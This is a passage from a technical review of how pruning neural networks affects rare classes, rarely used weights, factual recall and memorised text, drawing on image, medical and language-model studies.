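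There is a plausible reason to expect this. Each training step adjusts a weight according to its gradient, which is zero whenever the sending unit is silent. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A connection that never carries a signal therefore only shrinks. If its starting value is *w*₀, after *T* steps it has fallen to

*w*₀ · (1 − *η*₁*λ*) · (1 − *η*₂*λ*) · … · (1 − *η*_T*λ*)

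where *λ* is now the strength of the decay and *η* is the learning rate at each step.

The outcome is different for a connection that is active occasionally. In a simple case with squared error, a share *p* of the examples pull the weight toward an ideal value *w*\*, while decay pulls it toward zero all the time. The weight settles at

*w* = *w*\* · *p* / (*p* + *λ*)

Lee and colleagues trained their image classifiers with a weight decay of 0.0005. At that strength, a weight that is active on half the examples reaches 99.9% of its ideal value, one active on 0.1% of them reaches 67%, and one active on 0.01% reaches only 17%. Rarity has little effect until the fraction of examples on which a weight is active is about as small as the decay. Above that level, a weight's size depends mainly on what the task requires. The figures would differ for language models, because developers usually train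 them with optimisers that take relatively larger steps on weights with small gradients.

Han and colleagues pruned a small network for reading digits and found a pattern that fits this account. The digits sit in the middle of each image, so the pixels near the edges are usually blank. Magnitude pruning removed connections from those pixels much more heavily than connections from the centre. They also found that once a neuron had lost all its inputs or all its outputs, the penalty on large weights drove its remaining connections to zero during retraining.

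Language models offer a more precise test in their input embeddings, a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses a row only when it reads that token. Some tokens hardly ever occur in training, because developers often build the vocabulary from different text. A well-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", can make some models produce strange output. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, compared the embeddings of an open model, OLMo, with how often each token appeared in its training data. Several measures, including the norm of the input row, closely tracked this count across ten orders of magnitude.

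*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports extreme shrinkage in a related model, OLMoE, where 251 embedding rows had norms below one millionth. None of the corresponding tokens appeared in a 364-million-token sample of the training data. All but one of the rows had shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻¹², close to what the decay formula predicts for a row that never received a gradient.

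The rows for tokens that did appear in the sample all had norms between 0.11 and 0.60. Because the full training run was about 14,000 times as long as the sample, even a token that appeared once in the sample had probably occurred thousands of times in training. Frequency may still affect size within that range, as Land and Bartolo's result suggests, but the differences are much smaller than the collapse of rows that the model never used. The evidence therefore supports the claim that rows collapse when they are never used better than the claim that they collapse when they are rarely used.

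Even that rule depends on how engineers build the model. A language model also has an output table, with a row for each token it might predict next. Every training step adjusts all of these rows, since making one token more likely makes the others less likely. Some models use a single table for both input and output. Liu and colleagues found no near-zero rows for usable tokens in any of 101 such models, but found them in 67 of 190 models with separate tables. In the latter, 92% of the sampled tokens with near-zero input rows had normal-sized output rows. Some developers also exempt embeddings from weight decay.

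The clearest evidence that unused weights shrink is also hard to apply to pruning, because it comes from weights that Sun and colleagues do not prune. They prune only the layers between the input embeddings and the output layer, and those layers hold about 99% of the weights.

Weight decay can also harm rare tokens without making a recognisable set of weights small. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained language models on film reviews with different amounts of decay. Raising the decay setting from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss from 0.051 to 0.068, but increased the loss with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally from 0.066 to 0.163, so most of the harm fell on rare tokens. At 0.1, the setting used for OLMoE, the equally weighted loss rose only to 0.070, although OLMoE's training differed in too many other ways for a direct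 comparison.

Their theoretical analysis, of a simplified model, predicts a threshold. The model fails to learn a token that occurs *n* times among *N* training examples if, for a large vocabulary,

*n* ≤ *λ*₁ · *λ*₂ · *N*²

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the penalties on the output weights and on the internal representations. Output weights are larger for more frequent tokens in this analysis, but those of a neglected token do not fall to zero.

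### Small weights that matter

In the layers that engineers prune, a small weight may be heavily used. A weight can be small because its input is large, and Lee and colleagues point out that normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside a network, also affect the size of weights. Sun and colleagues used magnitude pruning and Wanda separately to remove half the weights from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The two methods should have done similar damage if small weights were mostly idle, so many of them were evidently important to the model's accuracy.

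It is less clear whether rare knowledge depends on small weights. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that the Pythia and GPT-2 families of language models process rare tokens through specialised neurons spread across the network, but this does not show how large those neurons' weights are. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) more directly challenge the idea that rare knowledge depends on small weights. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned model, and counted an original feature as surviving if it had a close match among the pruned model's features.

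Rare features survived pruning more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. With Wanda, another pruning rule, the figures were 85.2% and 35.1%. Survival fell steadily from the rarest group to the most common in 11 of 17 combinations of model, pruning rule and sparsity. One would expect the opposite if rare features depended mainly on small weights.

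The autoencoders may explain part of this result. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the features matched. Matches between the original and pruned models were far more common at low sparsity, but those comparisons used a single random seed, so both autoencoders probably started from the same values. A rarely active feature receives few updates during training, so it may stay close to its starting values and match its counterpart regardless of how pruning changed the language model. Survival also did not predict importance, since removing a surviving feature changed the model's output no more than removing a lost one.

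A cleaner test would compare the size of each weight in these middle layers with the activity of its input before pruning. Without that comparison, we cannot conclude from the loss of rare knowledge after magnitude pruning that the rule removed little-used weights.

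## Rare classes and unusual examples in pruned classifiers

According to premise 3, rare knowledge depends on the parts of a network that pruning rules remove. Image classifiers are a good place to start testing this because every training image has a label, so researchers can count how many examples of each class a network was trained on. Researchers have also pruned some classifiers at random, which helps show whether it matters which weights are removed.

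### Uneven losses behind a steady average

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gradually removed the smallest weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each of several sparsities (the share of weights removed). At 50% sparsity, average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes rose or fell significantly relative to that average. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy was 72.6%, and 637 classes had shifted significantly. The classes that did worse lost far more accuracy, on average, than the others gained.

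ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so class frequency can't explain much of this. Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual test images on which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% sparsity, these images made up about a tenth of the ImageNet test set. Many were difficult even for the unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. In a collection of celebrity faces, the images whose most common prediction changed with pruning more often showed attributes that were uncommon in the data.

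In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) directly tested how class frequency affects the damage from pruning. They used two collections of chest X-rays in which the number of training images per disease ranged from under 100 to over 70,000. They trained 30 networks on each collection and then deleted the smallest weights. They measured average precision, which is high when a network ranks X-rays that show a disease above those that don't. Averaged over all diseases, it did not fall significantly until 65% of the weights had been deleted for one collection and 60% for the other.

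Performance generally fell earlier and further on the rarer diseases. The team recorded the sparsity at which each disease had lost 20% of its original average precision. The rank correlation between this sparsity and the number of training images was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. The correlation between a disease's frequency and how well performance on it held up at 95% sparsity was 0.75 in both.

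Diseases that often appeared in the same X-rays also declined in similar ways, so frequency did not fully explain the pattern. In one of the collections, for example, emphysema is much more common than pneumomediastinum (air in the central part of the chest), but the two appear together relatively often. From the difference in frequency alone, Holste and colleagues expected a gap of about 0.58 between the two curves of decline, but the actual gap was 0.18. The network may use some of the same weights to recognise both conditions.

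### Four ways of pruning the same networks

Both studies removed the smallest weights, so they could not show whether this method selectively removes weights that rare classes depend on or whether rare classes are more easily damaged by any pruning. Khalid and colleagues compared four pruning methods on one of the same chest X-ray collections and on a collection of skin lesion photographs. The most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to 507 to 1. They pruned two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, removing up to 95% of the weights.

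The team applied magnitude pruning and random pruning to networks already trained on the medical images, and did not retrain them afterward. It applied the other two methods, SNIP and GraSP, to networks trained only on ImageNet, before training them on the medical images. SNIP scores how sensitive the loss is to each connection, and GraSP is designed to keep the connections that preserve a strong training signal.

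Rarer classes tended to reach a 20% loss of average precision at lower sparsity, and to have lost more by 95% sparsity. Khalid and colleagues report consistently high correlations with class frequency for every pruning method, on both collections and both networks. The amount of damage varied much more between methods. SNIP did the least damage overall and improved performance on some classes at low or moderate sparsity. GraSP reduced performance immediately but did little further damage as sparsity increased. Magnitude pruning did little harm until performance suddenly collapsed at high sparsity, while random pruning did severe damage almost immediately.

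### What random pruning can show

Random pruning removes weights regardless of which classes they serve, so the greater harm to rare classes suggests that those classes are more fragile rather than that their weights are selectively removed. The SNIP and GraSP results also support this explanation, because both methods were applied before any weight had learned to recognise a rare disease. That evidence is a little weaker because SNIP scores connections on a sample of labelled examples, so its scores could have been higher for connections that would help with common diseases. Training on the medical images also came after pruning, so the rare classes in those networks were harder to learn rather than forgotten.

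Khalid and colleagues combine the two ideas. They suggest that a network learns many overlapping features for common diseases but fewer for rare ones, and that pruning rules are then more likely to remove something needed to recognize a rare disease. The difference in overlap is enough to explain the random-pruning result. Selective removal may add to the harm under other rules, but these experiments don't show that it does.

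They also looked at which parts of an image most influenced each diagnosis. How far these regions shifted after pruning depended mainly on the method, with no consistent difference between rare and common classes. If pruning had removed the features used for rare diseases, the regions for those diseases might have shifted most. This is only weak evidence against such a loss, since a network can rely on the right part of an X-ray and still give the wrong diagnosis.

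The random-pruning result has several weaknesses. Some classes did not follow the trend, and the team trained each network from only three random starting points, while Holste and colleagues used 30. Random pruning also harmed common and rare classes alike at low sparsity, so it is hard to tell which failed first.

Average precision can also exaggerate the link with frequency. A network that guesses at random has, on average, a score about equal to the share of images that show the disease. Suppose one disease appears in 20% of images and has an average precision of 0.40, while another appears in 0.2% and has an average precision of 0.10. If pruning reduces the network to guessing, the scores fall to about 0.20 and 0.002. The common disease loses 50% of its score and the rare one loses 98%, even though the network can no longer recognise either.

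The same problem affects the 20% threshold. The common disease reaches it after losing 40% of its advantage over guessing, and the rare one after losing about 20%. Some correlation with frequency would therefore appear even if pruning harmed every class equally, particularly in networks that random pruning had almost destroyed. The problem affects SNIP's results less because its networks stayed further above guessing. A fairer test would compare the share of its advantage over guessing that each class lost.

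Some of the damage may also have little to do with lost knowledge. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. When pruning removed 80% of the weights from every layer, the first layer kept 38 of its 192 weights, and almost half of its filters lost all their inputs. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, while the macro-F1 score, which counts every class equally, halved from 0.542 to 0.271. Seventeen classes suffered substantial damage.

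Most of this drop was avoidable. When Biswas protected the 192 weights, which made up less than 1% of the total, the score fell by only 0.013. Biswas also repaired a damaged network without changing any weights, by recalculating the averages it used to rescale its internal signals. This left the score only 0.039 below the original. The networks that Khalid and colleagues pruned rescale their signals in a similar way, so part of their sudden collapse could have the same cause. That cause is less likely to explain the results of Holste and colleagues, who ranked weights across the whole network instead of removing the same share from each layer. Biswas found that ranking across the whole network also prevented the collapse.

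The evidence from classifiers therefore somewhat favors unequal fragility, though less decisively than the high correlations suggest. If fragility is unequal, premise 3 is not needed to explain why rare classes fail first.

### How rarity can make a class fragile

Overlap between units could protect a common class. Suppose a network recognises a rare class using three units, any one of which is enough, and a common class using thirty units, of which it needs at least ten. Both classes can therefore lose two-thirds of their units. If pruning removes each unit independently with a probability of one half, the network has a 12.5% chance of losing the rare class but only about a 2% chance of losing the common one.

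The rare class fails only if all three of its units disappear, which happens with probability

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

The common class fails if nine or fewer of its 30 units survive, which has a probability of about 2.1%. Both classes keep half their units on average, but random pruning is much more likely to remove too many from the rare class because it has only three.

This protection depends on how many units each class needs, as the table shows for heavier pruning. The last column is for a common class that needs only one of its 30 units.

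| Chance of removing each unit | Rare class fails (3 units, needs 1) | Common class fails (30 units, needs 10) | Common class fails (30 units, needs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 2.1% | almost never |
| 70% | 34.3% | 58.9% | almost never |
| 95% | 85.7% | almost always | 21.5% |

At 70%, the common class that needs ten units keeps only nine on average, so it fails more often than the rare class despite having more units. If overlap explains why common diseases did better even at 95% sparsity, they must also have needed a smaller fraction of their units. Khalid and colleagues proposed overlap as a hypothesis and did not count the units that supported each disease.

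Tran and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require counting units. Their bound on the harm from pruning, discussed earlier, depends on a group's gradient and on the curvature of its error. Smaller groups tend to have larger gradients. Curvature depends partly on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary, the point at which the network would change its answer. For a network that chooses between two answers and gives one of them probability *p*, closeness to the boundary is

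*p* · (1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 when the network is undecided (*p* = 0.5) but only about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A slight change in the weights can reverse an undecided answer, but reversing a confident one takes a larger change. That would also help explain why the disputed ImageNet images were already difficult before pruning.

The team tested these ideas on a network that classified face photographs by ethnicity. The largest group, labelled White, made up 42% of the data, and the smallest, labelled Others, made up 7%. Before pruning, the network was less accurate on the smallest group, which also had larger gradients. Magnitude pruning then drastically reduced accuracy on that group, while accuracy on the largest group stayed steady and even rose at high sparsity. It may have risen because the pruned network assigned more of its uncertain cases to the largest group.

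Pruning can also narrow such gaps. In another test, Tran and colleagues again used a small network to classify faces by ethnicity, but compared its accuracy across age groups. The gap between the best and worst age groups narrowed from 17.9 percentage points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 points at 90%. When they trained the pruned network to have the same loss on every age group, the gap at 90% sparsity fell to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 47.2%. The number of examples in each group had not changed, so a group's vulnerability depends on the training objective as well as on the group's size.

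### Rare, difficult or mislabelled

Gradients and distance from the boundary both reflect how well a network handles a class, and a common class can be difficult too. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 ImageNet images, half of them disputed, without telling them which. The disputed images were more likely to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (44% of disputed images against 9% of the others), or to show several objects (59% against 40%). They were also more likely to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). If the label is wrong, a pruned network may be marked wrong even though its answer is better than the label.

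Holste and colleagues had six radiologists make a similar comparison of 240 chest X-rays. The five rarest diseases appeared 3 to 15 times as often among the disputed X-rays as among the rest. The radiologists rated the disputed X-rays as somewhat harder to diagnose, but the difference was not statistically significant. They fully agreed with the labels on only 55% of the disputed X-rays and 57.5% of the others, so doubtful labels were common in both groups.

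Unusual examples are hard to tell from mislabelled ones by a network's confidence alone. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, built training sets in which 60% of the images were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had randomly shuffled labels. In one version, each typical image appeared twice and each atypical one once. By the end of ordinary training, the network gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of the atypical and mislabelled images. The researchers then trained it with flipped and cropped copies of the images on which it was least confident. Its confidence in the labels of the atypical images rose, while its confidence in the wrong labels stayed low.

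Rare examples can also occur within common classes. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the main obstacle to learning the long tail is a shortage of examples, not incorrect labels, and that a network may need to memorise individual cases to do well on it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found evidence for this in training images that substantially improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. In most cases, one training image helped with one unusual test image. A class with a thousand photographs could therefore include some kinds of picture that the network had seen only once, so counting examples per class can miss much of what is rare. These rare pictures may explain why pruning harmed the classification of particular ImageNet images even though the classes were similar in size.

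Text classifiers show a weaker link with class frequency. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) applied eight pruning methods, some of them random, to BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and to a BiLSTM, an older design trained from scratch. In two collections of documents sorted by topic, disputed texts appeared in every class, roughly in proportion to its size, except for the most common ones. If rarity were the main cause, disputed texts should have been concentrated in the rare topics. Instead, they were typically longer and used more difficult words.

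This does not rule out greater harm to rare topics. A document could have several topics, and Tropeano and colleagues counted it as disputed if the pruned and unpruned networks disagreed about any one of them. A document on one rare and one common topic would count even if pruning had affected only the common one. The count also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. It shows which texts are sensitive to pruning, but does not directly measure how much pruning harmed each topic.

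Tropeano and colleagues also found disputed examples concentrated among the training texts with the most influence on learning. In some cases with BERT, disputed examples made up 80–100% of the most influential texts. The influence score measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers early in training, so texts that are difficult at that stage score highly, whether they are rare, complicated or mislabelled.

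*Prune Responsibly* (2020) tries to separate frequency from difficulty statistically. It models each class's accuracy after pruning, controlling for sparsity and the unpruned network's accuracy on that class. Under-represented classes still did worse, and so did classes with more complex images. So when a network handles two classes equally well before pruning, the rarer one tends to lose more accuracy. Frequency seems to have its own effect, but a common class can also be vulnerable if its images are complex.

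## Facts, memorised text and reasoning in pruned language models

Most studies of pruned language models compare kinds of task, such as recalling a fact and following a rule in the prompt. They do not sort the facts into rare and common, because nobody labels a language model's training text fact by fact, whereas a collection of labelled X-rays comes with a count for each disease. Pruning affects some tasks much more than others. The differences seem to depend heavily on how specialised the model's mechanism for a task is, which is not the same as how rare the task is.

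### Recalling facts and reading them in the prompt

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six open models with up to 33 billion parameters, mainly with SparseGPT. They tested knowledge stored in the weights separately from the ability to use information in the prompt. Some questions came with no supporting text, so the model had to answer from its weights. Others came with a passage that contained the answer. In a third test, the passage contradicted the real answer with a made-up one, and the model had to give the made-up answer.

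Jin and colleagues measured what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% in relative terms, for example from 60% to below 57%. When the models answered questions without supporting text, the limit was 30% on one set of questions and 40% on another. It rose to 50% or 60% when the models were given a supporting passage, and to 70% when the passage contained made-up answers. After losing 60% of their weights, the models could still learn an artificial sorting rule from examples in the prompt.

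Performance on the made-up answers lasted longest under pruning, even though these answers were extremely rare because they contradicted what the models had learned. To give such an answer, a model only has to copy from its prompt, a skill that is useful in almost any text.

Among separately trained models of different sizes, the smaller ones were also much worse at recalling facts but nearly as good at using the prompt. These models weren't pruned, so no rule chose which weights to remove, and premise 3 cannot explain their poor recall. But a small model may never have learned the facts. *Cram Less to Fit More* reports that a model learns fewer facts than it could store when its training data contain too many, especially if some facts are far more frequent than others. The comparison between sizes therefore partly reflects how many facts each model learned, not how many a trained model loses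 when it is pruned.

A loss of facts in general also doesn't show that rare facts go first. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, 800 about common facts and 200 about rare ones, and pruning makes it lose 5% of those answers, or 50. It could lose 40 common facts and 10 rare ones, the same share of each, or all 50 could be rare, a quarter of the rare facts it knew. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to sort the questions by training frequency, perhaps with document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues, and test only the ones that the unpruned model got right. Few such tests seem to exist.

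### How the curvature edit works

Jack Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire report a partial test in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed directions, each a pattern of change across a whole weight matrix, rather than individual weights. The procedure has five steps.

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each position they recorded *a*, the activations entering a weight matrix *W*, and *g*, the gradients at its outputs. The gradients show how the loss would respond if each output changed slightly.
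2. They averaged these records into two tables, *A* = average of *aa*ᵀ and *G* = average of *gg*ᵀ. *A* describes which inputs tend to be active together, and *G* does the same for the gradients.
3. They split *A* into separate input directions, each with an average squared strength *μ*ⱼ, and *G* into output directions, each with an average squared gradient *λ*ᵢ.
4. They rewrote *W* as a sum of components, each of which connects one input direction to one output direction. The estimated curvature of the loss along a component is *λ*ᵢ · *μ*ⱼ.
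5. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total, 60% in their main language model, and set the others to zero.

The product in step 4 resembles the curvature in Optimal Brain Damage. However, Optimal Brain Damage also considers the size of each weight, while this edit removes low-curvature components regardless of their size.

The averaging makes memorised text vulnerable to this edit. If a model has learned a passage word for word, a small weight change in the wrong direction can stop it reciting the passage correctly, so the loss on that passage curves sharply. But the sensitive directions differ between passages, so averaging dilutes this curvature.

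Suppose the sample contains 1,000 memorised passages, each with a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and 1 along a direction that all the passages share. Averaged over the sample, the curvature is 1 along the shared direction and only 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 along each private one. The edit would therefore keep the shared direction and remove the private ones, even though each passage's curvature is 100 times as high along its private direction as along the shared one.

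Measurements inside OLMo-2 7B, the open model that Merullo and colleagues mainly studied, fit this account. At one late layer, activations were 23% stronger on memorised text than on ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions, but 26% stronger on ordinary text along the most curved tenth.

### What the edit removed

The team edited three of the model's 32 layers. The recitation test on web text gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and required it to produce the next 48 exactly.

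| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised web text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Trivia questions without a source | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia questions with a source | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
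| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Exact recitation is a strict test because one wrong token counts as failure. A model that got each token right 90% of the time, independently, would recite 48 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time. But the edited model usually got more than a few tokens wrong. Only 8.8% of its continuations of web text were at least three-quarters similar to the original. Given "Double, double toil and trouble", it repeated "toil and trouble" instead of going on to the next line of the witches' chant in *Macbeth*, though it could still continue the opening of the United States Constitution.

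The trivia results agree with Jin and colleagues. Before the edit, including a source in the prompt did not improve the model's score, but afterwards it raised the score by about seven percentage points. The edited model had lost some of its stored knowledge but largely kept its ability to use information in the prompt. It had also become somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about each token) rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

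Removing flat directions can also improve a network if what it memorised was wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels, and it memorised most of those labels. After a similar edit, it gave the false label for 3.5% of the randomly labelled photographs, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

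A simpler edit, which didn't involve measuring activity, had almost the same effect on recitation. The team split a weight matrix into components, ranked them by size alone and removed the smallest. The language model then recited 3.0% of the web passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. Memorised text therefore seems to depend heavily on small components of the weight matrices. For magnitude pruning, premise 3 requires a similar dependence on small individual weights, but this result doesn't show that, because a small component is spread across many weights. The team had also used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the same edits elsewhere in the model might be less selective.

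### Sorting facts by frequency

The partial test of frequency uses facts grouped into 26 relations, such as a country and its largest city, or a company and its chief executive. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations roughly by how often they occur in training data. After the edit, accuracy on the most frequent relations rose or fell by only a few points. Accuracy on the least frequent ones fell much further, and for companies and their chief executives it dropped by 78% of its original value.

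This fits the idea that rare facts disappear first, but the ordering is crude because it ranks relations rather than individual facts. A famous company's chief executive may appear in more documents than the largest city of a small country. The ordering also comes from an older model trained on different data.

A deeper problem is that the ordering is based on how readily each relation formed a linear pattern in the older model, not on an actual count. In a linear pattern, roughly the same simple transformation leads from, for example, any country to its largest city. Frequent relations tend to form such patterns. But many facts in a relation with such a pattern also share machinery, whereas the model may have to store the facts of other relations one by one. The test therefore can't separate rare facts from facts that share little machinery.

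Rare facts could also be at risk if they are more fragile than popular ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages in unpruned models. The models had stored the rare facts nearly as often as the popular ones, but had more trouble recalling those they had stored. It should take less damage to stop a model from recalling a fact that it could barely recall before pruning.

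A model may store facts differently even when it can recall them all perfectly. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), further training on popular facts made models about 10% more factual than further training on obscure ones, including when the models could already produce every fact in its original form. The gap shrank with longer initial training, as the models saw every fact more often. If fragility follows the same pattern, a fact's risk of being lost depends more on whether the model has seen it often enough than on whether it saw other facts more often. Neither of these studies tested pruning, so they only make it plausible that some facts are more fragile than others.

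### Narrow machinery or rare knowledge?

Simple sums must be common in the training data, yet editing OLMo-2 harmed its arithmetic more than its trivia. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that rarely used knowledge disappears first. In one word problem, three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model worked out all three numbers correctly, in the same words as the original model, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, its accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

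Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised individual sums, and a particular one, such as 20 + 80 + 160, could be rare even though arithmetic as a whole is common. Alternatively, exact calculation may require directions that the model uses for few other kinds of input.

Results on true-or-false expressions support the same conclusion. A puzzle such as "False or not (True) and False" is probably rarer in ordinary text than a sum, but the edited model got better at such puzzles and worse at arithmetic. It may solve the puzzles with general mechanisms for following rules and keeping track of words, whereas arithmetic relies on narrower ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the frequencies of the two skills are guesses.

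Narrow machinery may still be "rarely used" in the sense that it is seldom active. Suppose one training document in ten contains a sum, each document has 1,000 tokens, and the answer takes up one token. Then only one token in 10,000 requires an exact calculation. Averaged over all tokens, the machinery for sums would look almost inactive, even though a tenth of the documents contain sums. Premise 3 is more plausible if "rare" refers to how often the machinery is active than if it refers to how many documents contain the knowledge.

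Other experiments confirm that a few specialised parts can be essential to a common skill. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, worked with models built for mathematics or programming. They gave each neuron the score

(average activity on the task − average activity on other tasks) ÷ standard deviation

where the other tasks were everyday conversation and questions about a passage. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% of neurons reduced the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 94.5% to 68.7%. Removing only about 10% of neurons, but the highest-scoring ones, made performance collapse completely.

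This score measures narrowness directly, because a neuron that is equally active on mathematics and conversation scores zero regardless of how active it is. But high-scoring neurons are also very active on the task, so some of the collapse may have come from removing a large part of the signal. The models were also specialised, and a general model may spread its mathematical ability more widely.

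### Attention heads and verbatim text

Attention heads provide a clearer case of selective removal. The earlier comparison of random and targeted removal in GPT-2-XL came from *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, an October 2026 study by Aryan Chowdhury and Riza Batista-Navarro. They gave every head an on-off switch and trained only the switches, keeping the model's weights fixed. Training favoured turning heads off but penalised any increase in the loss on a sample of text, which in one version came from Wikipedia.

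That version switched off 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, and the model became slightly better at predicting other Wikipedia text. It could still continue only 473 of the 5,540 passages it had previously continued word for word from a 32-token prompt. The random control for this model is unreliable. Its counts of surviving passages are identical whether 729 or 558 heads are switched off, which suggests a mistake in at least one set of figures.

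The results for Pythia-2.8B, another open model, are more informative. Both methods removed 396 of its 1,024 heads.

| Pythia-2.8B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Passages still recited (32-token prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Targeted removal | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Random removal | 18.30 | 4,326 |

Random removal did far more damage to the model's general ability, yet it left more memorised passages intact. If those passages had merely been fragile, random removal should have erased more of them. The switches must therefore have selected heads that mattered more for reciting text than for predicting Wikipedia articles. With 50-token prompts, however, about the same number of passages survived either method, although targeted removal still caused no loss of performance on Wikipedia text. Some of the removed heads may have been useful for kinds of text that the Wikipedia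 sample did not represent.

The unpruned Pythia-2.8B also predicted memorised passages more confidently than other text. Its top-ranked token outscored the runner-up by 8.79 on average in memorised passages, but by only 2.01 in other text. Targeted removal cut the margin on memorised passages to 3.60 and barely changed the margin on other text. In the pruned classifiers, by contrast, the vulnerable examples were often ones classified with low confidence even before pruning.

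One possible reason is that removing many heads disrupts their shared focus on particular earlier positions in memorised text. In Pythia-2.8B, a head was 40% more likely on memorised text than on other text to put nearly all its attention on a single earlier position, and different heads more often attended to the same position. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that their evidence for this mechanism is only correlational.

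However, memorised text is not necessarily rare. The web passages in the curvature study include instructions for resetting a page's zoom, notices about upgrading Flash and lists of the HTML tags allowed in comments. Such boilerplate appears on many websites, and Merullo and colleagues had to remove many near-identical copies from their collection. The famous quotations are not obscure either. Both studies show that pruning can remove word-for-word memory while sparing general ability, but this is better evidence about specialised parts of the network than about the effect of training frequency.

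### Rarely active features that seem to survive

The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from the sparse autoencoders of Borobia and colleagues, introduced earlier, in which rarely active features seemed to survive pruning better than frequent ones. A layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large stock called its dictionary:

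*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *z* is the strength of that direction for the current token. Nearly all the *z* values are zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, analysed a public set of autoencoders in which only 16 of 32,768 directions are active for any one token.

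Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is a feature. Some features have an obvious meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one that responds to percent signs and another that responds to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes".

The contrast between rare and common features was even greater in Llama 3.2 1B than in Gemma 3 1B. After magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity, 77.2% of the rarest fifth of features had a close match in the pruned model's autoencoder, compared with 1.5% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones. If that were true of knowledge in general, rare facts should be among the most likely to survive pruning.

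But a rarely active feature is very different from a rare fact. The Gemma 3 dictionary had 9,216 features, so its rarest fifth contained only about 1,840, far too few to have one for each obscure fact the model knows. The features with a match were also no more important to the model's output than those without one.

The quality of the models and autoencoders is also a concern. The models had only 1–2 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 410 before any pruning, which the team partly attributes to the short passages it used. Even on the unpruned models, the autoencoders did not explain 36–41% of the variation in the activations. Li examined public autoencoders of the same general type in smaller models, and those left 6–17% unexplained.

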